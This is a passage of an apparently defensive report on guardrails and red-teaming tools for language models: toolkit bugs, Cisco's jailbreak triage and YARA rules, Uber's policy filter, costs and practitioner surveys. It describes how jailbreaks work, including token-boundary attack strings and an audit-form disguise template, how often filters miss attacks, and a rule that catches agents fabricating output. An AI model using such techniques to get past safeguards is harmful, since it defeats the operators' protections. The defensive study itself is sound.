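| Rewriting examples (TextAttack) | Text | Yes, to test or train a filter |

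Some providers will train a private copy of a hosted model on examples a customer uploads, but the customer still doesn't get the gradients needed to run ART's adversarial training.

### Bugs in research code

Even a team that only wants to test its model can get wrong results from a toolkit. Beyer and colleagues found several bugs in existing research code, including one that affects attacks built from tokens. Suppose a request ends in "lam" and a search program finds that adding the token "p" defeats the model. When someone types the combined text, the model may receive the single token "lamp" instead, and the attack no longer works. The attack succeeded in the test, but nobody could use it against a hosted service that accepts only text.

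Earlier tools checked for impossible token sequences by converting only the added string to text and back, which misses cases where tokens at its edges merge with the surrounding text. Beyer and colleagues convert the whole conversation instead. In 3,000 attack runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, their check caught 2 per cent more impossible sequences than existing checks, and affected 94 per cent of the runs. In some cases, up to 15 per cent of the candidates that passed the older checks were impossible.

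They also corrected errors in spacing and in the markers that show where each turn of a conversation ends. With the same attack, model weights and harmful requests, these corrections raised attack success rates by up to 28 per cent on some models. The earlier code had made those models look safer than they were. An error of this size could easily change which of two models a buyer prefers.

Another bug appears when researchers run prompts of different lengths together in a batch to save time. With the standard code, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to a prompt in a batch as to that prompt run alone only 19 per cent of the time. The corrected code raised this to 71 per cent.

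Such errors are hard to spot partly because researchers often publish a new attack with its own code instead of adding it to a shared toolkit, and they use different judges to decide what counts as harmful. Some models' conversation templates also insert today's date, so the same test can give different results on different days. To make scoring more consistent, Beyer and colleagues released a companion package, JudgeZoo, with 13 judges from earlier work. It warns users when their settings differ from the original ones.

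In the paper's comparison of test frameworks, neither garak nor HarmBench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. A retailer using garak would therefore need to add its own legitimate refund requests to the test, because otherwise a model that refuses every request could get an excellent score.

AdversariaLLM does measure this, but it works only on models with downloadable weights and doesn't directly support defences added around a model, such as SmoothLLM. The retailer could use it to help choose between open models, but not to test a rented assistant and its filter together.

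### Are the tools still maintained?

In June 2026, ART's latest version was 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The project had averaged a release about every five weeks, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, so eleven months was a long gap. People still used it, with about 27,700 downloads in 30 days, though some of these came from automated systems.

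Updates can also remove features. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, version 1.20.0 dropped support for two older machine learning frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks and tools that worked only with them. A team that relied on one of those tools had to replace it or stay on an old version without later fixes.

ART has had serious security flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in the component that runs ART's tests on Kubeflow, a system for managing machine learning jobs. The component loads a model file without blocking hidden code, so an attacker who can replace the file can run programs on the testing machine. releasealert.dev lists this flaw and two others in the same component, all rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The other two let an attacker run code through the test's settings.

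All three flaws affect versions up to 1.20.1, so in June 2026 an operator couldn't fix them by installing a newer release. A team that never runs the Kubeflow component is probably not exposed to them, and a team that doesn't need the component can delete it. For the flaw in the NVD entry, a team could also turn on the missing safety setting.

TextAttack released version 0.3.11 in August 2026, more than two years after the previous version, which was already on the project's *Releases* page in May 2024. The release notes for that earlier version mention that the developers had switched off some automated tests because of problems with computing resources. They still describe the project as "alpha".

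The Python Package Index, which distributes TextAttack, verified that the new files came from the project's own publisher. This makes a fake upload less likely, but the index doesn't audit packages for flaws. TextAttack also downloads models and datasets when it runs, so a team that wants repeatable results has to keep copies of those too.

An operator should make the same checks on a guardrail framework's releases, open security reports and dependencies before using it in a customer-facing service. The checks matter more in that setting because a faulty update can stop the whole service.

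### What a three-person team would have to do

Suppose three people run the retailer's assistant, which uses a hosted model and handles 20,000 conversations a month. They are considering a guardrail framework on every message, a monthly test with garak or PyRIT, and a fixed-rule filter. The figures for working days in this table are invented.

| Option | Tasks at the start | Recurring work | Days in the first year |
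|---|---|---|---|
| Framework in the request path | Connect it, host its detector, set the threshold on past conversations, decide what happens when a check fails (10 days) | Review blocked customers, install and test updates, deal with faults (3 days a month) | 46 |
| Scheduled testing | Build a test copy with fake orders, write refund attacks and honest requests, define failure (5 days) | Run the tests, read the failures, update the tool (1.5 days a month) | 23 |
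| Rule filter | Check each refund's order and amount, add running totals, limit messages per account (2 days) | Change the rules when products or policies change (0.5 days a month) | 8 |

At $600 a day, the framework costs $27,600 in the first year, the tests $13,800 and the rules $4,800. The framework costs $1,900 a month more than the rules, before computing costs.

Blocked customers could cost more than the staff time. If the framework's detector flagged 5 per cent of honest conversations, as Prompt Guard 2 did in Albrethsen and colleagues' test, it would block about 1,000 a month. At $5 each, that adds $5,000 and brings the framework's extra cost to $6,900. If the framework stopped ten false refunds a month that the rules missed, those refunds would have to average more than $690 for it to pay for itself.

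The rules and the tests together would take the team 31 days' work, which is less than the framework would take. The tests can show the team which rules are missing, but they don't stop attacks themselves. If nobody has time to fix the problems the tests find, the $13,800 is wasted.

A larger company might reasonably choose the framework. If it runs 15 assistants that need the same six checks, it can manage the checks in one place instead of writing the connections separately for each assistant. For one assistant with one hosted filter, calling the filter directly is simpler.

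### Why a tool can be useful in testing but not in live traffic

Tests can run slowly because no customer is waiting for the result. If each reply takes three seconds, a search of 800 attempts takes 40 minutes for a single scenario, which is fine overnight. A live service must respond much faster, but even a guardrail framework built for live use can add many seconds when it relies on a large model.

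False alarms also do much less harm in a test, where they take a few minutes of someone's time instead of blocking a customer. If the tool crashes during a test, the team can rerun it the next day, but if it crashes in the request path, the operator has to let messages through unchecked or stop answering customers.

A test machine can also be isolated and given only fake orders and no real passwords, so an attacker who exploits a flaw like those in ART can do little damage. On a server that handles live requests, the same flaw could expose customers' orders or the refund system.

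The provider may change a hosted model after release, so the retailer should repeat its pre-release tests on a schedule and after each known change. When the retailer updates the testing tool, it should run the old and new versions against the same model on the same day. Otherwise it could mistake a correction in the tool for a change in the model, as the bugs that Beyer and colleagues found suggest.

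### When the operator owns the model

A bank that trains its own fraud classifier can use most of ART's defences because it has the weights, gradients and labelled data that the retailer lacks. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but the bank does it before release. The hardened classifier has the same structure as the ordinary one and runs at the same speed, and the bank can usually deploy it without ART.

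Other defences have to run on each request. A detector that reads activations, such as Anthropic's probe, adds little computation. Randomised smoothing adds much more because it runs the model many times. If a small classifier takes 5 milliseconds, 32 runs in a row take 160 milliseconds, which is tolerable for a loan decision.

Smoothing protects only against small changes in the numbers. A borrower who claims an income of $90,000 instead of $30,000 has made a large change, so the bank would do better to check a payslip. The case for these defences is stronger for models that a company ships to its customers, such as the antivirus software in Raff and colleagues' review.

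The owner of a language model with downloadable weights has similar options, and can train a probe on the activations, harden the model against attacks and use AdversariaLLM to measure the result. The retailer could get these options by replacing its hosted model with an open one, but its three-person team would then also have to run the model's servers, which is a lot of extra work to protect $80 lamps.

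## What it takes to run a defence in production: engineering reports and surveys

A filter keeps costing money after launch because attackers, customers and the model behind the service all change. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of maintaining a filter, describing the system behind Cisco's commercial guardrails. They know of no method that stops every new attack on a language model, so they try to respond quickly to each one, as makers of antivirus software do.

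### One new attack at Cisco

Suppose a researcher posts a paper about a new jailbreak, a template that disguises a forbidden request as a half-completed audit form. Every night, Cisco's software collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It removes duplicates, extracts the text and gives each item a priority score from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E)/3

T is the score for the attack technique, M for the models it affects and S for the credibility of the source. E covers how easy the attack is to carry out, whether a text pattern could catch it and whether training data exists.

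If the audit form gets 5 for T, 4 for M, 2 for S and 4 for E, it scores about 3.7. Raising S, the source's credibility, to 5 would bring the score to about 4.7. Cisco gives research preprints a lower credibility score because nobody has reviewed them and some are theoretical, so a serious attack that first appears in a preprint can initially rank lower. Items that score above a threshold go to an analyst, and the software archives the rest.

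A language model drafts a report on how the attack works, what damage it could do and how to detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the original paper, looks for harmless text that resembles the attack, and finds out whether existing defences already cover the attack.

If the template has fixed wording, the analyst writes a rule in YARA, a tool that security teams originally used to identify malware by patterns in its text or code. The rule might block any message that contains the form's heading and at least two of its field names. This would let through a customer who only mentions an audit, but it would also miss an attacker who renamed the fields.

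Cisco tests the rule in three stages. Engineers first scan every prompt in the company's database and compare what the old and new sets of rules flag. They then run the complete guardrail, with the new rule, on a large set of prompts. This step is quick and takes little computing because the classifier hasn't changed and the software can reuse the classifier's stored scores. Finally, they release the rule gradually to customers.

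Meanwhile, a program rewrites each harmful request on a list in the style of the audit form. Cisco retrains its classifier on the results, so the developers don't have to wait for enough real attacks to train on. The classifier may learn to recognise reworded versions that the rule misses.

Language models and people label the data, and the harmless examples need especially accurate labels. Suppose Cisco wants a filter that blocks at most 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, and tests it on 100,000 prompts labelled harmless. If 500 of them are really attacks, a perfect filter will flag those 500 and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent.

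### Why a rule ships before a retrained model

A new YARA rule affects only messages that match its pattern, so engineers can list in advance which stored prompts it would block. Retraining a classifier changes its weights and can shift the score of any message. If the threshold is 0.5, a customer's complaint that scored 0.48 before retraining might score 0.53 afterwards and be blocked.

The average false positive rate can hide a change in which requests are blocked. A classifier might block 10,000 out of a million honest requests both before and after retraining, with only 6,000 requests in common. Its false positive rate would still be 1 per cent, but it would now block 4,000 requests that it used to let through. Some of these may come from a business customer whose orders all use the same wording, and that customer's whole process would stop working.

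Cisco therefore takes several days to weeks to release a retrained model. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same prompts, and analysts and developers review the differences. They correct some repeated mistakes with extra rules. They then run the new version in shadow mode, in which it classifies live traffic but doesn't block anything. If the false positive rate, the detection rate and the share of messages flagged all look acceptable, they move customers over gradually.

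Cisco never edits a version after releasing it and keeps old versions running alongside new ones, so it can roll back just by sending traffic to the old version again. Shadow mode can still miss problems, because Cisco can't always see customers' real prompts and sometimes has to rely on synthetic or previously collected ones.

Rules can also raise false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a fixed rule that looks for repetitive text as a sign that an AI agent has made up its output. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule flagged star ratings from about ten legitimate sources because ratings often repeat. The developers fixed it the same day, and it raised no alarms during the 26-day test that followed. If the unfixed rule had been live, it would have made the same mistake every day. Similarly, if the furniture retailer blocked repeated messages, it might block customers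 who paste the same order confirmation twice.

### What Cisco's account leaves out

Swanda and colleagues write that use by large companies has "validated the platform's effectiveness", but they give no detection rate, false positive rate or response time. They call rule updates rapid without saying how long they take. They also don't say how many analysts the system needs or what it costs, which a company would need to know before building something similar.

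Cisco sells this protection, so its claim of success should be read with some caution. Its description of the work is easier to trust, because companies that built guardrails for their own use describe similar steps. IBM, for example, has run a guardrail on its internal AI platform since late 2023. According to *OneShield* (2025), the guardrail typically handles thousands of requests a day, and updates go through the usual code review and testing.

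### Uber's editable list

Uber uses a filter that its staff can update without retraining the model. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model compares each request and reply with a written list of what the company's agent is supposed to do, then outputs "allow" or "block". Uber also tried a specially trained classifier, but it did worse on agents not in its training data and needed retraining when an agent's job changed.

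One round of edits to the list cut the share of unwanted messages that got through from 9.9 to 4.7 per cent on Uber's test set, while the false positive rate stayed at about 3.6 per cent. The researchers chose the edits by studying errors on that same test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new messages.

A list of permitted requests also worked much better than a list of forbidden ones, catching 93.5 per cent of requests outside the agent's job compared with 14.5 per cent. A furniture shop, for example, can describe its assistant's job in a page or so, but it can't list everything else that people might ask. The shop does have to keep the list of permitted requests up to date. If it lets the assistant change delivery dates but doesn't add this to the list, the filter may block every customer who asks for a new date.

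Uber therefore still needs a careful release process. Staff test each new list on clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. A person must approve the list before it goes through shadow mode and a limited release. If something goes wrong, Uber goes back to the previous list.

To apply the list, Uber chose a model that missed more attacks so that it would block fewer honest customers. This model approved 99 to 100 per cent of honest requests, but also 15 per cent of a set of attacks. A smaller model approved only 7 per cent of the attacks but blocked 7 to 15 per cent of honest requests. In a million requests that include 1,000 attacks, the smaller model would stop 80 more attacks and block at least 60,000 more honest requests.

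Pal and colleagues report that in production the filter wrongly blocks under 1 per cent of interactions and wrongly allows under 2 per cent, but they don't say how many interactions they checked. The system also rejects 2.1 per cent of prompts as too long, without classifying them. If most of those came from honest users, the figure of under 1 per cent can't include them. Pal and colleagues didn't evaluate the filter against indirect injection or attacks spread over several turns.

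Uber runs the model on its own hardware because outside services couldn't consistently respond within 100 milliseconds. On one processor, half the checks took less than about 25 milliseconds. About 93 per cent of the text is the same in every check, so the system can reuse most of its earlier calculations. A retailer that copied this design would have to run its own servers or accept a slower check.

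### The recurring work behind any filter

These accounts suggest that running a defence involves several regular tasks. A fixed-rule filter needs most of them too, but usually on a smaller scale.

| Task | Trained classifier | Rule filter |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record the message, score, version and decision | Record which rule blocked the request and why |
| Labelling | Label samples of blocked and allowed messages | Check a sample of blocked requests |
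| Setting thresholds | Repeat after each retraining | Review limits such as a refund cap when prices change |
| Appeals | Judge whether the customer was honest | Usually check a fact, such as the price paid |
| New attacks | Create data and retrain | Add a rule if the attack has a fixed form |
| A new main model | Retest, and perhaps retrain | Retest rules about wording; refund limits rarely change |
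| Release | Days to weeks of testing | A shorter silent test |

You can't tell from logs alone how well a filter works. If the share of messages it blocks rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the cause could be more attacks or more false alarms, and someone has to read a sample to find out. At Uber, a stronger model labels messages without access to the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and some where they agree, since both could be wrong.

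Reviewing the classifier's decisions might take a small retailer about two days a month. Suppose the classifier blocks 1 per cent of 20,000 monthly conversations. At two minutes each, staff would need almost seven hours to read the 200 blocked conversations and another ten hours to read 300 that got through. At $600 a day, this would cost roughly $1,250 a month. When a rule blocks a refund because it exceeds the price paid, staff can check the decision in seconds.

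Appeals can reveal mistakes that staff would miss in the logs, because the customer knows what happened with the order. But many blocked customers will leave without complaining, so the number of appeals is a poor estimate of the false positive rate. Some attackers will appeal too, so staff should check the order before approving a refund.

When the main model changes, an output filter may receive different kinds of replies, and the new model may be vulnerable to different attacks. A probe that reads the model's activations, like Anthropic's, would probably need retraining, while a cap in the refund function would work as before.

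Rules save the most work when they check facts, such as who placed an order. A list of banned phrases can need almost as much attention as a classifier, because the operator has to update it for new wording. An operator who chooses rules to save work should therefore start with rules for tool calls.

### Surveys from before chatbots were common

Surveys can show whether companies have the people to run a defence. Most of the larger surveys on attacks against machine learning cover earlier systems, such as image classifiers and fraud detectors, so they are mainly useful as history.

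Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a machine learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. They asked how the organisations protected their models and which attack would hurt them most. All 28 called the security of their AI systems important, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of organisations ready to do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 per cent.

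Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools, though the paper's summary puts the figure at 25 out of 28. One organisation that rented its machine learning expected the supplier to make it robust. The furniture retailer might assume the same about its rented assistant, but the supplier can't know the shop's refund rules.

Awareness was also low among individual practitioners. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, asked 83 people 25 questions in 2020. The survey described four kinds of attack, and 24 per cent of the respondents had heard of none of them. Yet 65 per cent called securing their models important or very important, though knowing that the survey was about security may have encouraged that answer. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey, only 94 finished it, and they were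 probably more interested in security than most.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw their systems and mark where attacks might happen. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models, and four thought that defending against such attacks was someone else's job. But one participant had seen ordinary criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud.

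Some participants already had defences without thinking of them that way. For example, they had people check a model's results to improve quality, which also makes some attacks harder. Researchers who simply ask companies in a survey whether they defend their models could therefore underestimate how much protection those companies have.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners up to 43 questions, including what outsiders could see or change in their systems. About 37 per cent allowed outsiders no queries, 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100 and another 16 per cent set no limit. Only 5 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed in eight of the 11 papers they compared on attacks without inside knowledge of a model.

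These numbers don't transfer directly to public chatbots, partly because Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

Companies may also add defences only after they feel threatened. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, found that the number of defences a company used depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target. If companies do wait for a threat, a lack of defences may reflect a low estimate of the risk more than the cost of protection.

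### What newer surveys show about cost and readiness

The largest recent study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), covers language model agents in general, with security as one topic. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed the responses of the 86 whose systems were in use or on trial. They also interviewed 20 teams. The questions covered how teams built and tested their agents and what problems they faced.

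The interviewed teams put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security, and mostly relied on limiting what the agent could do. One agent that investigates software failures can write a report for engineers but can't change the live system. Another has only the permissions of the employee using it. In the survey, 68 per cent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

These teams therefore got much of their protection from level-five defences, which also made their agents more reliable. But about half of the surveyed agents served a company's own employees, who have less reason to cheat their employer than strangers do, so the teams' experience doesn't prove that such limits are enough for a refund desk.

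The interviews also help explain why a company might avoid training its own classifier. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without extra training. Teams said training took a lot of work and that they might have to repeat it when the underlying model changed. Even without training, a new model could break prompts and tests that had worked with the old one, so some teams kept old models running alongside new ones.

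Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own contacts and professional events, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole industry. The teams' reasons for their choices are more useful to an operator than the exact percentages.

More specialised surveys are very small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. People with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while experience with machine learning made no clear difference. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) asked seven members of one company's development team to judge three methods for identifying threats to their system. Their answers may help a similar team choose a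 method, but can't be generalised to the industry.

Self-reports are most reliable about things people can observe directly, such as whether their company has assigned anyone to model security or whether retraining took longer than planned. They are much weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed, since some go unnoticed. When a team calls a defence expensive, that explains its decision, but another company can't use it to estimate its own costs. The retailer could get a better estimate by recording the hours its staff spend on the filter during a three-month trial.
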